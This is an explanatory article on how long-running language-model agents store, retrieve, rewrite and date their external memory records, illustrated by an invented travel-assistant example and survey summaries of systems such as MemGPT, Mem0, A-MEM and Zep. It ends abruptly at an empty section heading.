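# Memory editing and retrieval in long-running AI agents

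## How a language-model agent can have a long-term memory

A language-model agent is a software system that uses a large language model, a program trained to continue text, to work on a task over many steps with tools such as web search, a file system or a booking service. A personal assistant may follow one user's preferences for weeks, and a coding agent may return to the same project over many days. Information from earlier days is stored outside the model, in files or a database, and software copies part of it into the text that the model receives. Memory editing means changing those stored texts, and memory retrieval means selecting which of them the model receives for a particular decision.

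### Why the model keeps nothing between calls

The base model is a trained language model whose weights, the billions of numbers set by training, are fixed. Software calls the model by sending it a text, and the model generates a continuation one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) expresses the call as a function, $p_\theta(y \mid x)$, which gives the probability of each continuation $y$ for an input text $x$ and weights $\theta$. The function has no term for earlier calls, so each call depends only on its input text, known as the context window, and the fixed weights. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers et al., 2023) calls language models "stateless" for this reason.

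Chat products make it easy to overlook that a language model doesn't remember earlier messages, because the software sends the conversation so far along with every new message. Tool use works in much the same way. *Memorix* (2026) explains that when the model's output contains a tool request, the surrounding software runs the tool and appends the result to the context window, and the model continues from the longer text. The software that assembles the context, runs the tools, and reads and writes the saved material is called the scaffold, or harness. Within a session, continuity comes from this growing text. To provide continuity across sessions, the scaffold has to save some information before the text disappears and put some of it back into the context later.

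OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, gives its agents long-term memory by storing it in a folder of Markdown files, which are plain text with light formatting. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, the model remembers only what is saved to disk, and "there is no hidden state". A file named MEMORY.md holds durable facts, preferences and decisions, and dated files hold daily notes. The agent's default instructions, reproduced in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), include the line "You wake up fresh each session" and a list of files to read before anything else. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* points out that the model does not really choose to read its personality file, because the scaffold has already inserted that text when generation begins.

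Such a folder is a store, a durable collection of records outside the model's weights. A record is one item in the store, whether a fact, an episode, a lesson or an instruction. Removing the store does not change the model. In *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), long-term memory is an optional component that a programmer attaches to an unmodified agent, and uninstalling it returns the agent exactly to its original state.

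An agent's context window can leave out much of what is in its memory store, so a record can be intact on disk without influencing anything the agent does. OpenClaw's default instructions reserve MEMORY.md for direct chats between the agent and its user, so the same agent may answer in a group chat without it. According to a later version of the *Memory overview*, the scaffold also leaves out memory files whose recorded origin marks them as untrusted.

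### Writing, managing and reading

Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, describes agent memory as a loop of writing, managing and reading, and condenses it into two equations. At step $t$:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t,\ R(M_t, x_t),\ g_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t,\ x_t,\ a_t,\ o_t,\ r_t)$$

The first equation describes how the agent reads its memory and acts. The new input, such as a user's message or a tool's result, is $x_t$; $M_t$ is the current memory; $R$ is retrieval, which selects records and places them in the context window; $g_t$ is the current goals; and $\pi_\theta$ is the model, which produces the action $a_t$. The second describes how the agent writes to its memory and manages it. $U$ takes the current memory, the input, the action, the feedback $o_t$ from the environment and any reward signal $r_t$, and produces the memory for the next step.

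In these equations, the memory $M$ can change over time while the weights $\theta$ stay fixed. If an agent with the same weights and scaffold responds differently to the same message and goals in September than it did in March, the cause is either randomness in text generation or a change in $M$.

Du expects the operation $U$ in a well-designed system to summarise, remove duplicates, rank by priority, resolve contradictions and sometimes delete, as well as append. In *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) divide this work into formation, which turns raw material into candidate records, and evolution, which merges those candidates with what the store already holds, or corrects or discards older material. They add that none of these operations has to run at every step. Some systems read the store once, at the start of a task, while others read it before each action.

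Either the model or the scaffold can start a memory operation. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* supports both. The model can call tools to remember, search, update or forget. Before each turn, the scaffold also builds a query from recent events and inserts related records without a request from the model. Systems differ in how they rank candidate records.

Because each of the two equations uses the other's output, errors can persist. Du warns that one bad write can pollute the store for many steps. A wrong record leads to a wrong action, and the agent then stores the episode of that action, which can seem to confirm the original record.

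### Kinds of record

The usual names for the contents of a memory come from psychology, where Endel Tulving separated memory for events from memory for facts in 1972. Sumers and colleagues applied the scheme to language agents, dividing memory into working, episodic, semantic and procedural. Working memory is the material currently in use. Du equates it with whatever fits in the context window, while Sumers and colleagues define it more broadly as a data structure that persists between calls and supplies part of each input. The other three are long-term, and with self-description they make up four kinds of record.

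- **An episode** records something that happened at a particular time. Du's example comes from Generative Agents, a simulated town of 25 characters: Isabella saw Klaus painting in the park at 3pm. The system stores the observation with a timestamp and a score for its importance.
- **A fact** holds apart from any one occasion. If a user corrects the date format on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February, Du suggests, the three episodes may yield the record that this user prefers DD/MM/YYYY. Deriving a new record from several older ones in this way is consolidation.
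- **A skill** is a reusable procedure. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, saves each routine it has verified as runnable JavaScript, together with a description in ordinary language by which it can find the routine again.
- **A self-description** is the text that tells an agent who it is, what it values and how it behaves. The file SOUL.md in *Is this machine playing?* (2026) contains lines such as "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily."

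Sumers and colleagues count an agent's knowledge about itself as semantic memory, but several recent systems store self-description separately. *SemaClaw* (2026) keeps accumulated knowledge in one file and the agent's role, style and lasting constraints in a second file, which stays fixed for the agent's lifetime. The agent Ada, the subject of *Measuring What Persists* (2026), runs on a commercial model with unchanged weights, and its scaffold injects an identity document called the Card into every session. Treating such text as a separate kind of memory is practical because a self-description, including any mistake in it, enters every session whatever the topic, whereas a fact about train tickets matters only when the scaffold retrieves it.

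Episodes and facts also age differently. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) criticises the four-part scheme for ignoring this. It compares a claim about the quality of a training method with the experience of a user's correction about that method yesterday. It argues that newer evidence should replace the claim, while the experience should fade unless it leads to a lasting pattern of behaviour. Letting experiences fade is debatable, since an old episode may be the only surviving evidence for a fact. But the distinction is sound. If a user gives her address in March and later moves, it is still true that she gave that address, even though it is no longer hers.

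In practice, the boundaries between types of memory are often blurred. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) contrasts today's agents with Soar, an older hand-built architecture that kept its types of memory apart by design. In a language-model agent, a skill, a fact and an episode are often pieces of text that differ only by a tag, and nothing in the running system prevents a lesson about how to do something from overwriting a fact. *Procedural Graphs* (2026) describes skills as stored partly in the model's weights and partly in prompt templates, skill libraries and workflow scripts. The type of memory still affects risk. Sumers and colleagues consider writing new procedures significantly riskier than writing episodes or facts, because a faulty procedure can introduce bugs or let the agent subvert its designers' intentions.

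### Document search, long context and weight editing

Agent memory most closely resembles retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a document collection and puts matching passages into the context window before the model answers. The two often use the same software, including the search index. Ding and colleagues distinguish them by how the stored material gets written. A document-search system generally reads from a fixed collection that other people maintain, while an agent fills its store from its own observations and actions. The agent's store therefore has problems that a fixed collection mostly avoids: an untrusted message can be saved as a record, a true record can become outdated, and a deletion has to reach every copy and summary derived from the original. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction has become less clear, since some retrieval systems now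 update their own material and some memory systems are tested on document question-answering. The most useful way to tell them apart is probably still to ask whether the agent's own activity changes the collection.

An agent needs a store even if its context window can hold its entire history, because the contents of the window are lost when the call ends. A scaffold that resends the complete history each time must keep that history somewhere between calls, so it also has a store, with a very simple rule for reading it. Resending everything also runs into engineering limits, though these may recede. *Agent Memory* (2026) treats this approach as the natural baseline and reports that reasoning and recall degrade significantly in long sequences. *AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that leading models accept inputs on the scale of millions of tokens, but that processing them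 takes a lot of computation and models tend to underuse material in the middle.

Developers can also put new information into the model itself. Fine-tuning continues training on new examples, and knowledge editing alters weights to change what the model produces about a particular fact. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of correcting a country's current head of state in the weights, which requires retraining, knowledge editing or a patch through further alignment training. Each of these risks unintended effects on other abilities. The relevant knowledge is spread across billions of parameters, which makes it hard to inspect, and a single set of weights has to serve millions of users with different histories. Sumers and colleagues observe that storing a sentence is also cheaper and quicker than updating parameters.

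Memory editing in agents, unlike knowledge editing in models, changes text outside the weights. Hu and colleagues call memory stored as text token-level memory and find it the most common form; the alternatives they describe keep information in the weights or in the model's internal numerical states. A person or a program can find, read and replace individual pieces of text, and a change takes effect without training the next time the scaffold loads the record. NVIDIA's *Workspace Files*, a guide to running OpenClaw in an isolated environment, describes two methods for users: asking the agent to update its memory or persona, and editing the files by hand.

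That ease of access can leave memory files weakly protected. In *Is this machine playing?*, the agent treats SOUL.md as read-only because the file's last line is an instruction to do so, which is a much weaker barrier than a technical lock. Reading a record shows what text the model may receive, but not how the model will respond to it.

### Mara's travel assistant

An invented example shows the difference between store and context. When Mara, who lives in Lyon, starts using a travel assistant in March, the store holds two records: a self-description ("You are Mara's travel assistant; ask her before paying for anything") and a skill ("To book a trip, settle the origin and dates, compare the options, ask Mara, then pay"). The table omits both because the scaffold places them in every context window.

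| Session | Also in the context window | Change to the store by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March | Mara's message: she wants a weekend in Paris, lives in Lyon, and would rather not fly on short trips | New episode: the request, her remark about flying and the train booking. New facts: "Mara lives in Lyon"; "Mara would rather not fly on short trips" |
| 20 May | Mara's message: she has moved from Lyon to Oslo. Retrieved: "Mara lives in Lyon" | New episode: what she said about the move. New fact: "Mara lives in Oslo". The Lyon fact stays, with a mark that the Oslo fact has replaced it |
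| 8 September | Mara's message: she wants a weekend in Gothenburg. Retrieved: "Mara lives in Oslo"; "Mara would rather not fly on short trips" | New episode: the request and the assistant's proposal |

In September, Mara doesn't mention her home or her dislike of flying. The assistant proposes a train from Oslo because the context window contains two sentences from the store alongside her message. The March and May episodes and the old Lyon fact remain in the store but aren't used in that call. If the scaffold had retrieved the Lyon fact instead of the Oslo one, the same base model would probably have planned a journey from the wrong country. If the scaffold hadn't retrieved her travel preference, the model might well have offered a flight.

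Even the correct record is ambiguous, because "short" in the stored sentence could refer to distance, travel time or the length of Mara's stay. She lived about two hours by train from Paris when she made the remark.

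## Retrieval: which stored records reach a decision

In the September session, only two of the five stored records about Mara reached the model. Most systems score each stored record against the current request and copy the few that rank highest into the context window.

### From a request to text in the context window

The scaffold first forms a query. The simplest query is the user's message, here "a weekend in Gothenburg". Some scaffolds have a model analyse the message first. *RaMem* (Yang, Kan and colleagues, 2026) splits each question into the information it asks for and the conditions a valid record must meet, such as a date range or the people involved.

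Next, the scaffold computes an embedding of the query. An embedding is a list of numbers, often a thousand or more, that a separate model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Software compares two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and close to 0 when the texts are largely unrelated. The scaffold usually embeds each record once, when storing it, so only the query needs embedding when a request arrives.

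The cosine alone can serve as the record's score. Many systems add a second score for shared words, commonly BM25, because embeddings can blur names and dates. The scaffold then sorts the records and keeps the top $k$. *MEMOIR* (Anand, Raj and colleagues, 2026) keeps five records in most of its tests and fifteen in comparisons with other systems. With $k=5$, the sixth record has no effect on the decision, even if it scores only a thousandth of a point below the fifth.

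Finally, the scaffold inserts the text of the selected records into the context window, either alone or with details about where it came from. "Mara lives in Lyon" looks current, whereas "Mara lives in Lyon (said on 12 March)" includes a date the model can use to detect that the information is old.

### The Generative Agents rule, with numbers

The historical starting point for scoring is the simulated town described by Park and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memories still use its rule:

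$$\text{score} = \alpha_{\text{rec}}\cdot\text{recency} + \alpha_{\text{imp}}\cdot\text{importance} + \alpha_{\text{rel}}\cdot\text{relevance}$$

Recency is $0.995^h$, where $h$ is the number of game-world hours since the system last retrieved the record, so it halves about every 138 hours. Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns when the system creates the record; the prompt's examples are brushing teeth for a 1 and a break-up for a 10. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the record and the query. The system rescales each score to a 0-to-1 range by subtracting the lowest value among the records and dividing by the range of values. Park and colleagues set all three weights to 1.

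Suppose Mara's assistant uses this rule on 8 September, with real hours in place of game hours, and has room for two of the three facts. The importance ratings and cosines below are invented. An arrow shows the rescaling.

| Record | Last retrieved or written | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score, all weights 1 | Score, recency weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mara lives in Oslo" | 20 May | 1 | 6 → 1 | 0.42 → 0.6 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
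| "Mara would rather not fly on short trips" | 12 March | 0 | 5 → 0.5 | 0.50 → 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| "Mara lives in Lyon" | 20 May | 1 | 4 → 0 | 0.30 → 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

With equal weights, the model receives the Oslo fact and the preference, and the assistant books a train from Oslo once Mara agrees. With the recency weight at 2, the Lyon fact ranks second. The model then receives two home addresses and nothing about flying, so it may well propose a flight, and book it if Mara doesn't object. Any recency weight above 1.5 has this effect. The Lyon fact is marked as replaced by the Oslo fact, but the rule has no term for that mark.

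The recency column also shows a weakness in the rescaling. Before rescaling, the May records have a recency of about 0.0000016 and the March record about 0.0000000004. All three are practically zero, but rescaling turns the negligible difference between May and March into the largest possible one. A decay factor that suited a simulation lasting a few days works badly over months. The scores also depend on the other records in the store. If the scaffold had used an unrelated record about receipts an hour earlier, that record would have a recency of 1 and the other three would fall to about 0.

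### What ranking misses, and the alternatives

Ranking by similarity can retrieve a record that matches the topic of a question but comes from the wrong time or situation, a problem Yang and colleagues call context collapse. Their system stores the time of an event separately from the dates of the session in which the speakers mentioned it. When a question implies a date range, the system puts records from sessions that overlap that range first and keeps the others as a fallback, since a wrongly inferred date could otherwise exclude the right record.

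RaMem was tested on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long, multi-session conversations, with answers scored by word overlap with a reference. With GPT-4o as the model, the four category scores average 46.5 for RaMem and 39.1 for SimpleMem, the best of the rival systems. The published averages show a larger gap, 51.66 against 39.06, but only SimpleMem's matches the plain average of its four category scores.

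Retrieval by similarity also fails when the answer shares neither wording nor topic with the question. In *Continuum Memory Architectures for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Logan (2026) asked two systems what else was happening when the user saw a deer. Ordinary ranked retrieval returned only the deer sighting. A system that also stored links between successive events returned a fall on the pavement and the knee pain that followed. But both systems failed on almost half of the 30 questions of this kind.

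An agent can instead load some text every time, as OpenClaw does with MEMORY.md in direct chats. Ranking errors then can't keep that text from the model. But the text takes up space in every call, so the file has to be short, and it lacks whatever nobody thought to put there. An outdated line also enters every decision. Park and colleagues give a single example of what a general summary loses. When they summarised all the experiences of Isabella, a character who runs a café, and asked what she was passionate about, the model's answer was vague and mentioned collaborations and cleanliness. With retrieved records, the answer mentioned planning events and making people feel welcome. Mara's preference about flying probably belongs in the always-loaded text, since it is short and matters on most trips, but a complaint about one hotel probably doesn't.

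An agent can also store records as a graph, with links between people, events and facts, and search by following the links from a starting point. In Zep, as *Retrieval-Driven Memory Reconsolidation for Long-Term LLM Agents* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes it, facts also carry the period for which they hold. A search starting at Mara could follow "lives in" and take the link valid in September. *MemoryLACE* (2026) follows links from current records to older or conflicting ones, so the model can see the history of a fact. Such a search misses connections that nobody recorded, repeats any mistakes in the links, and depends on finding a good starting point. Before following any links, Song and colleagues' graph system found 84.87% of the supporting evidence on LoCoMo but 40.52% on LongMemEval, a second benchmark, so the benefit of a graph depends heavily on the questions.

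The agent can also direct the search itself by writing queries, reading the results and deciding whether to continue. This helps when the first result reveals what to look for next, but it requires more model calls, and the model has to notice that something is missing. In *HiMem* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a search starts with short notes and moves on to full episodes only if a model judges the notes insufficient. A note saying that Mara lives in Lyon appears to answer where she lives, so the search would stop there even if she has since moved. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that outdated knowledge can persist in this way.

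Giving the agent more choice brought little measurable benefit in one direct comparison. For questions that needed the graph, Song and colleagues let the model choose between two ways of following links. The model answered 160 correctly, compared with 159 when the system always used the better of the two.

### How retrieving a record can change it

In the Generative Agents rule, every retrieval resets the record's last-access time. The Lyon fact had high recency in September because the scaffold had retrieved it in the May session, when Mara said she had moved. If the scaffold had not retrieved it since March, its score would have been 0 at any recency weight. Measuring recency from the last access keeps useful records easy to find, but also wrong ones that come up often.

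Anand and colleagues go further and reward records for apparent usefulness. After each answer, their system updates the importance $w$ of every record it retrieved:

$$w \leftarrow \min(1,\ w + 0.3\,\tau\,d)$$

Here $\tau$ is the share of the record's words that also appear in the answer, and $d$ reduces the credit for records further down the ranking. Importance then multiplies the record's similarity score in later searches, roughly doubling it at full importance, but doesn't change the record's text.

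This creates a feedback loop, because only retrieved records can receive credit. To counter it, the system adds a bonus of $0.05\sqrt{\log(1+t)/(1+n)}$, where $t$ is the number of queries so far and $n$ is the number of times the system has retrieved the record. The bonus gives rarely used records an occasional chance of being retrieved. The system never lowers a record's importance, because letting importance decay reduced retrieval scores by 4.60 to 5.92 points on questions that combine several records.

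The benefits are small. Without feedback, the top five records contained 58.82% of the evidence needed to answer LoCoMo's questions. Feedback without the bonus added 0.42 points, which could be chance. The gain was 1.50 points (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 2.59) with the bonus and with credit only for answers the model gave with high confidence. Anand and colleagues warn that a confidently wrong model can still reinforce irrelevant records. For example, if the assistant confidently but wrongly planned a trip from Lyon, the Lyon fact would still receive credit.

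Logan argues that change through use should be a requirement. He defines a Continuum Memory Architecture as a memory system with six properties:

- It keeps information across sessions.
- It retains some records more strongly than others.
- Every lookup alters how accessible records are later.
- Retrieval can follow associations between records.
- The system represents the order of events.
- It consolidates detailed records into more general ones.

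He calls these necessary conditions for long-term agent memory and considers a system that lacks any of them a form of document retrieval. With GPT-4o as judge, his implementation beat a retrieval baseline using the same embeddings in 82 comparisons, lost in 10 and tied in 39. However, Logan has not published the test materials, and the two systems differed in several respects. The four tests covered updated facts, events close in time, indirect associations and ambiguous words. None of them isolates the effect of changing a memory whenever the system reads it, so they don't establish that the third property is necessary.

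Zhang and colleagues' system revises the wording of records as a result of recall, whereas last-access times and usefulness scores leave it unchanged. When the notes can't answer a question but the original episodes can, the system extracts the missing information from the episodes, which never change, and compares it with the existing notes. It then adds a note if the information is independent of the existing ones, updates a note if the information extends it, or deletes a note if the information contradicts it.

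This revision raised the system's LoCoMo score from 63.44 to 69.29 when it used only its notes, but by only about 0.28 points when it could also use episodes, the unedited record of what happened. The episodes contributed much more to the full system's score than the notes did. Removing the episodes lowered the score from 80.71 to 69.29, while removing the notes lowered it only to 79.63.

### Reconsolidation in software and in people

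Song and colleagues take their central idea from reconsolidation, the theory that human and animal memories become open to change when recalled. Their system, REALM, stores entities, events, episodes and facts as points in a graph. Each link between points has a weight from 0 to 1 that helps determine which records the system reaches when it follows links.

After each answer, a model examines the question, the answer and the retrieved records. It can add a link between two of those records, or strengthen or weaken an existing one, and it outputs a confidence $c$. Strengthening changes the weight $w$ to $w + c(1-w)$, so a link at 0.5 rises to 0.8 when the confidence is 0.6. The instructions forbid the model to delete links or edit the records' content at this stage, so its changes affect only how likely retrieval is to reach one record from another.

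Song and colleagues measured the effect by running the system with and without this step, using GPT-4o-mini both to answer questions and to judge the answers. With the step, accuracy rose from 73.96% to 75.97% on LoCoMo and from 62.98% to 65.11% on LongMemEval. Shuffling the order of the LoCoMo questions made little difference.

The second result is weaker evidence than it looks. LongMemEval has only one question per history, which leaves nothing for the system to learn from, so the researchers generated one to six practice questions for each history from the session that contains the answer to the real question. The practice therefore exercised links close to the right evidence, whereas questions in ordinary use wouldn't be so closely related to the one that comes later. The largest gain in any LongMemEval category was from 30.00% to 36.66%, on questions about preferences, and two extra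 correct answers out of 30 would produce a gain of that size.

The comparison with human memory is loose. *A critical perspective on updating drug memories* describes the theory that a recalled memory becomes fragile for minutes to hours, when new learning or a drug can alter it, and then stabilises again. REALM has no such period, and its update doesn't change the memory's content. HiMem is closer to the theory on this last point, because it revises the memory's text.

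REALM also differs from human memory in what triggers a change. It updates its links after every question, whereas in people retrieval alone does not seem to be enough. *Repeated Labilization-Reconsolidation Processes Strengthen Declarative Memory in Humans* reports that recalled memories became changeable only after a particular kind of reminder. A review, *Is Reconsolidation a General Property of Memory?*, concludes that some mismatch between expectation and experience appears to be necessary, though not sufficient. HiMem revises notes only when they have failed to answer a question, so it is again the closer match to human memory.

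Animal studies suggest that older and stronger memories resist alteration, according to *The surprising subtleties of changing fear memory*, although researchers dispute whether age and strength are true limits. In REALM, by contrast, weakening at a given confidence removes a fixed share of a link's weight above the minimum, so a strong link loses more weight than a weak one.

The human evidence is contested. *Modification of episodic memories by novel learning* reports a failed replication and cites another group that failed to find the effect in seven experiments. Stemerding, Stibbe and colleagues (2022), in *Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation*, could not reproduce an earlier result from their own laboratory, though they say problems with their data complicate the interpretation. *Reactivation-Dependent Amnesia for Contextual Fear Memories* finds signs of publication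 bias in rodent studies of drugs given around the time of recall. Reconsolidation may be useful for design ideas, but it gives little reason to expect that a particular update rule will help an agent. The case for REALM has to rest on its benchmark results, which show a modest improvement.

### The same records under a new ranking rule

Suppose that on 7 September a developer raises the recency weight in Mara's assistant from 1 to 2. The next day, the assistant proposes a flight where it would have proposed a train, even though a comparison of every stored record before and after the update finds no difference.

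Whether the assistant's memory has changed depends on whether "memory" means the records it stores or the records that reach a decision. In Du's notation, the stored memory $M$ is the same, but the retrieval function $R$ is different. Someone who asks what the assistant has on file about Mara gets the same answer as before, but her preference has no more effect on the decision about Gothenburg than if it had been deleted. The second meaning is more useful for explaining the assistant's behavior.

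Changing the ranking rule can have a large effect on retrieval. On LoCoMo, Anand and colleagues found that their full ranking rule placed 11.92 percentage points more of the needed evidence in the top five than cosine similarity alone. They had tuned the word-matching part of the rule for LoCoMo and switched it off for LongMemEval, so a rule that suits one set of conversations may not suit another. Replacing the embedding model or lowering $k$ can also change which records reach the language model.

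Some of these changes are recorded outside the text. Last-access times, importance scores and link weights are usually stored in the database, so a full copy would preserve them. The ranking rule is part of the scaffold's code, so an investigator trying to reconstruct why the assistant offered Mara a flight would need the version of that code in use on 8 September as well as the records.

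## Writing and editing: how records are created, replaced and removed

Raising the recency weight changed what Mara's assistant proposed without changing any records. Editing the records can also change an agent's memory. Memory systems differ mainly in who decides on an edit and what happens to the earlier text.

The decision to create or change a record can come from the user, who tells the agent to remember something, from the agent during a task, from a background process that works through past conversations, or from the operator, meaning the person or company that runs the agent. The earlier text can stay beside the new record, stay but be marked as replaced (supersession), be overwritten with new wording (in-place rewriting), or be removed (deletion). Mara's assistant used supersession in May, when it kept "Mara lives in Lyon" and marked it as replaced. Several of the best-known systems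 would have overwritten or deleted that sentence.

### Agents that edit their own memory

Packer, Wooders and colleagues (2023), in *MemGPT*, modelled agent memory on a computer's operating system, which moves data between a small working memory and a large disk. Their system divides the context window into three parts:

- The system instructions explain how the memory works, and the model can't change them.
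- The working context is a block of text of fixed size. It holds key facts about the user and the persona that the agent adopts.
- The queue holds recent messages, with a summary of older ones at the top.

The model edits the working context by calling functions that add text or replace a passage. If an edit fails, for example because the block is full, the scaffold returns an error. If the block contains "Lives in Lyon" on 20 May, the model can replace those words with "Lives in Oslo", and the block then keeps no record of Lyon.

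When the text fills about 70% of the context window, MemGPT's scaffold inserts a warning so that the model can save important details. When the window is full, the scaffold removes a batch of messages from the queue, such as half of them, and generates a new summary from the previous summary and the removed messages. It also saves every message indefinitely in a searchable database, so MemGPT keeps the original conversations even when it overwrites the text in the block that came from them.

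GPT-4 correctly answered 32.1% of test questions about five earlier chat sessions when it had only a summary of them, and 92.5% as part of MemGPT. Most of the gain probably comes from MemGPT's message database, which let it search the full conversations. The test provides little evidence about editing, because the people who wrote the chats each kept to one consistent persona, so the agent seldom had to replace a fact about them.

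MemGPT's working context also holds the agent's persona, its description of itself. The agent can rewrite this persona with the same functions it uses to edit a user's address, and the new version is in the context window from the next call onwards. Two of MemGPT's creators later founded Letta, a company that continues the project and calls these always-loaded texts memory blocks.

### Memory as ordinary files

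Other agents edit text files. Anthropic's *Memory tool* documentation for Claude lists six commands: `view`, `create`, `insert`, `rename`, `delete` and `str_replace`, which swaps one passage for another. The developer's application runs these commands on storage the developer controls. Anthropic automatically adds an instruction telling Claude to check the memory directory before doing anything else and to record progress, because the context could be reset at any moment.

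In the documentation's example, `str_replace` changes "Favorite color: blue" to "Favorite color: green". The application should make the change only if the old text appears exactly once in the file, which prevents an edit in the wrong place. The command doesn't save a copy of the old text. If the model leaves out the new text, the command deletes the old text.

The developer's code also affects which records survive. According to the tool description Claude reads, the create command "creates or overwrites" a file. Anthropic's reference version returns an error if the file already exists, but developers may choose to overwrite it. So the same request can fail in one application and overwrite an old file in another. Anthropic also advises developers to periodically delete files that haven't been accessed for a long time. If the limit were three months and the assistant had last opened the file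 containing Mara's preference about flying in March, that preference would be gone by September.

*MemOS* (2025) criticises this style of memory management because commands for creating, updating and deleting records don't provide version management or access control on their own. Anthropic's hosted service for running agents adds both. According to *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, an operator can give agents read-only access to a memory store shared across the organisation and let them write to a separate store for each user. *Using agent memory*, also from Anthropic, explains that every change creates an immutable version, so the operator can still see text that has been overwritten.

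Deleting a memory in such a service leaves its old versions in place. Anthropic's *Versions de mémoire* specifies that they remain for at least a set retention period, unless someone deletes the whole store. Only redaction can change their content. If Mara asked for her old address to be forgotten, the agent could delete the file and never see it again, while the address remained in the version history.

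An agent using OpenClaw's Markdown files may keep an old record or overwrite it. A daily note about Mara's move in May can sit beside the note from March, but an agent that corrects her address in MEMORY.md may overwrite the old one. Users can also edit these files by hand, so a single file, even the self-description in SOUL.md, can contain edits by both the agent and the user, and the text doesn't show who wrote which line.

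### Editing after every exchange

An agent that controls its own memory may simply forget to update it. Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, describe a system that checks for updates after each exchange of messages, whether or not the agent requests it:

1. A model reads the new pair of messages, a summary of the conversation and the ten preceding messages. It extracts facts worth keeping.
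2. For each new fact, the system retrieves the ten existing records with the most similar embeddings.
3. A model compares the new fact with those records and chooses one of four operations.
4. The system carries out the chosen operation.

The model chooses ADD if no equivalent record exists, UPDATE if the new fact adds to an existing record, DELETE if it contradicts one, and NOOP if the store needs no change. On 20 May, the model would extract "Mara lives in Oslo", find "Mara lives in Lyon" among the similar records, and delete the Lyon record. The system would also have to add the Oslo fact, or the assistant would have no record of where Mara lives.

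What survives depends partly on how the model words the new fact. "Mara moved from Lyon to Oslo in May" keeps the old address, while "Mara lives in Oslo" omits it. The comparison can also miss facts that depend on the old address. A record that Mara usually departs from Part-Dieu, Lyon's main station, doesn't directly contradict the new address and may not be among the ten records the model is given.

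Chhikara and colleagues also built a version that stores facts as links in a graph. When a new fact makes an old link obsolete, this version marks the link as invalid instead of deleting it, so the system can still reason about the past. The graph version scored about 2% higher overall than the basic version on LoCoMo. The two versions also organise and search their records differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much keeping the old facts contributed.

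*A-MEM* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory system inspired by the Zettelkasten, a method of keeping linked notes on cards. Each note in the system contains the original message, its time, keywords, tags, a short description written by a model, an embedding and links to other notes. When a new note arrives, the system finds the existing notes with the nearest embeddings, and a model decides which of them to link to it. The model then decides whether to revise each neighbour's description, keywords and tags, and any revised note replaces the old one.

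Suppose the description in the March note is "a Lyon resident planning a weekend in Paris". After the May message, the model might change it to "a trip Mara planned before moving to Oslo". The model doesn't revise the original message or its date, so they should survive, but the earlier description is lost. Because the embedding covers both the description and the message, the revision can also affect which later queries retrieve the note. One new record can therefore change how the agent finds and interprets several old ones.

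With GPT-4o-mini, A-MEM had the highest word-overlap score in four of LoCoMo's five question categories. It used about 2,500 tokens per question, compared with about 16,900 for putting the whole conversation in the context. With the stronger GPT-4o, putting the whole conversation in the context scored higher than A-MEM in two categories. These comparisons test the complete system, including its search and links, so they don't show whether revising old notes helps.

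### Ending a fact without deleting it

*Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a system designed to keep outdated facts together with the dates when they were true. Zep first saves each message unchanged as an episode. A model then reads the message alongside the four preceding ones and extracts entities, such as Mara and Oslo, and the facts that connect them. It also converts phrases such as "two weeks ago" into calendar dates by counting back from the time of the message.

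A model then compares each new fact with related older ones. If two facts contradict each other over the same period, Zep sets the older fact's end date to the newer one's start date. For Mara, the Lyon fact would end when the Oslo fact begins. Zep also links facts to episodes, so it can trace either address back to the message it came from.

Zep records when each fact was true in the world and when the system treated it as true. Each of these two timelines has a start and an end, so every fact has four timestamps. Rasmussen and colleagues present this as new for knowledge graphs built by language models, but *post-graph-rag* (2026) traces the general method to database research from 1999. It also explains that a system needs both timelines because the first shows what was true in 2019, for example, while the second shows what the system would have returned in March, before it received a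 correction.

*TGMS* (2026) separates two reasons for an edit. If the world has changed, the system ends the old fact, which remains correct for its period. If the system learns something new about a period it already covers, it records a new belief for that period and keeps the earlier belief in its history. Suppose Mara doesn't say in May when she moved, and the assistant assumes that it was on 20 May, the day of her message. On 15 June, she mentions that she actually moved on 10 April. Under this scheme, the store would then contain:

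| Fact | When it was true | When the system believed this |
|---|---|---|
| Mara lives in Lyon | From 12 March, with no end date | 12 March to 20 May |
| Mara lives in Lyon | 12 March to 20 May | 20 May to 15 June |
| Mara lives in Oslo | From 20 May | 20 May to 15 June |
| Mara lives in Lyon | 12 March to 10 April | Since 15 June |
| Mara lives in Oslo | From 10 April | Since 15 June |

If asked now where Mara lived on 25 April, the assistant should answer Oslo. On 1 June it would have answered Lyon, and the table shows why. With only one timeline, the June correction would replace the May date, and the facts alone would not show what the assistant believed when it made an earlier booking.

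Zep keeps dated facts, but it rewrites some of its other text. When a new message mentions an entity that Zep has already stored, it generates an updated name and summary. A new summary of Mara could omit Lyon even though the dated fact survives. Zep also consistently prioritizes newer information, so a careless remark can cause it to mark a correct fact as ended. The *Context Graph overview* in Zep's current documentation still describes dated facts with links to their sources, and warns that a link doesn't guarantee that the fact is correct.

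Later systems have adopted parts of this design. *ElephantBroker* (2026), for example, stores when an event happened, when the system received it and the period for which a fact holds.

### Training a model to choose its edits

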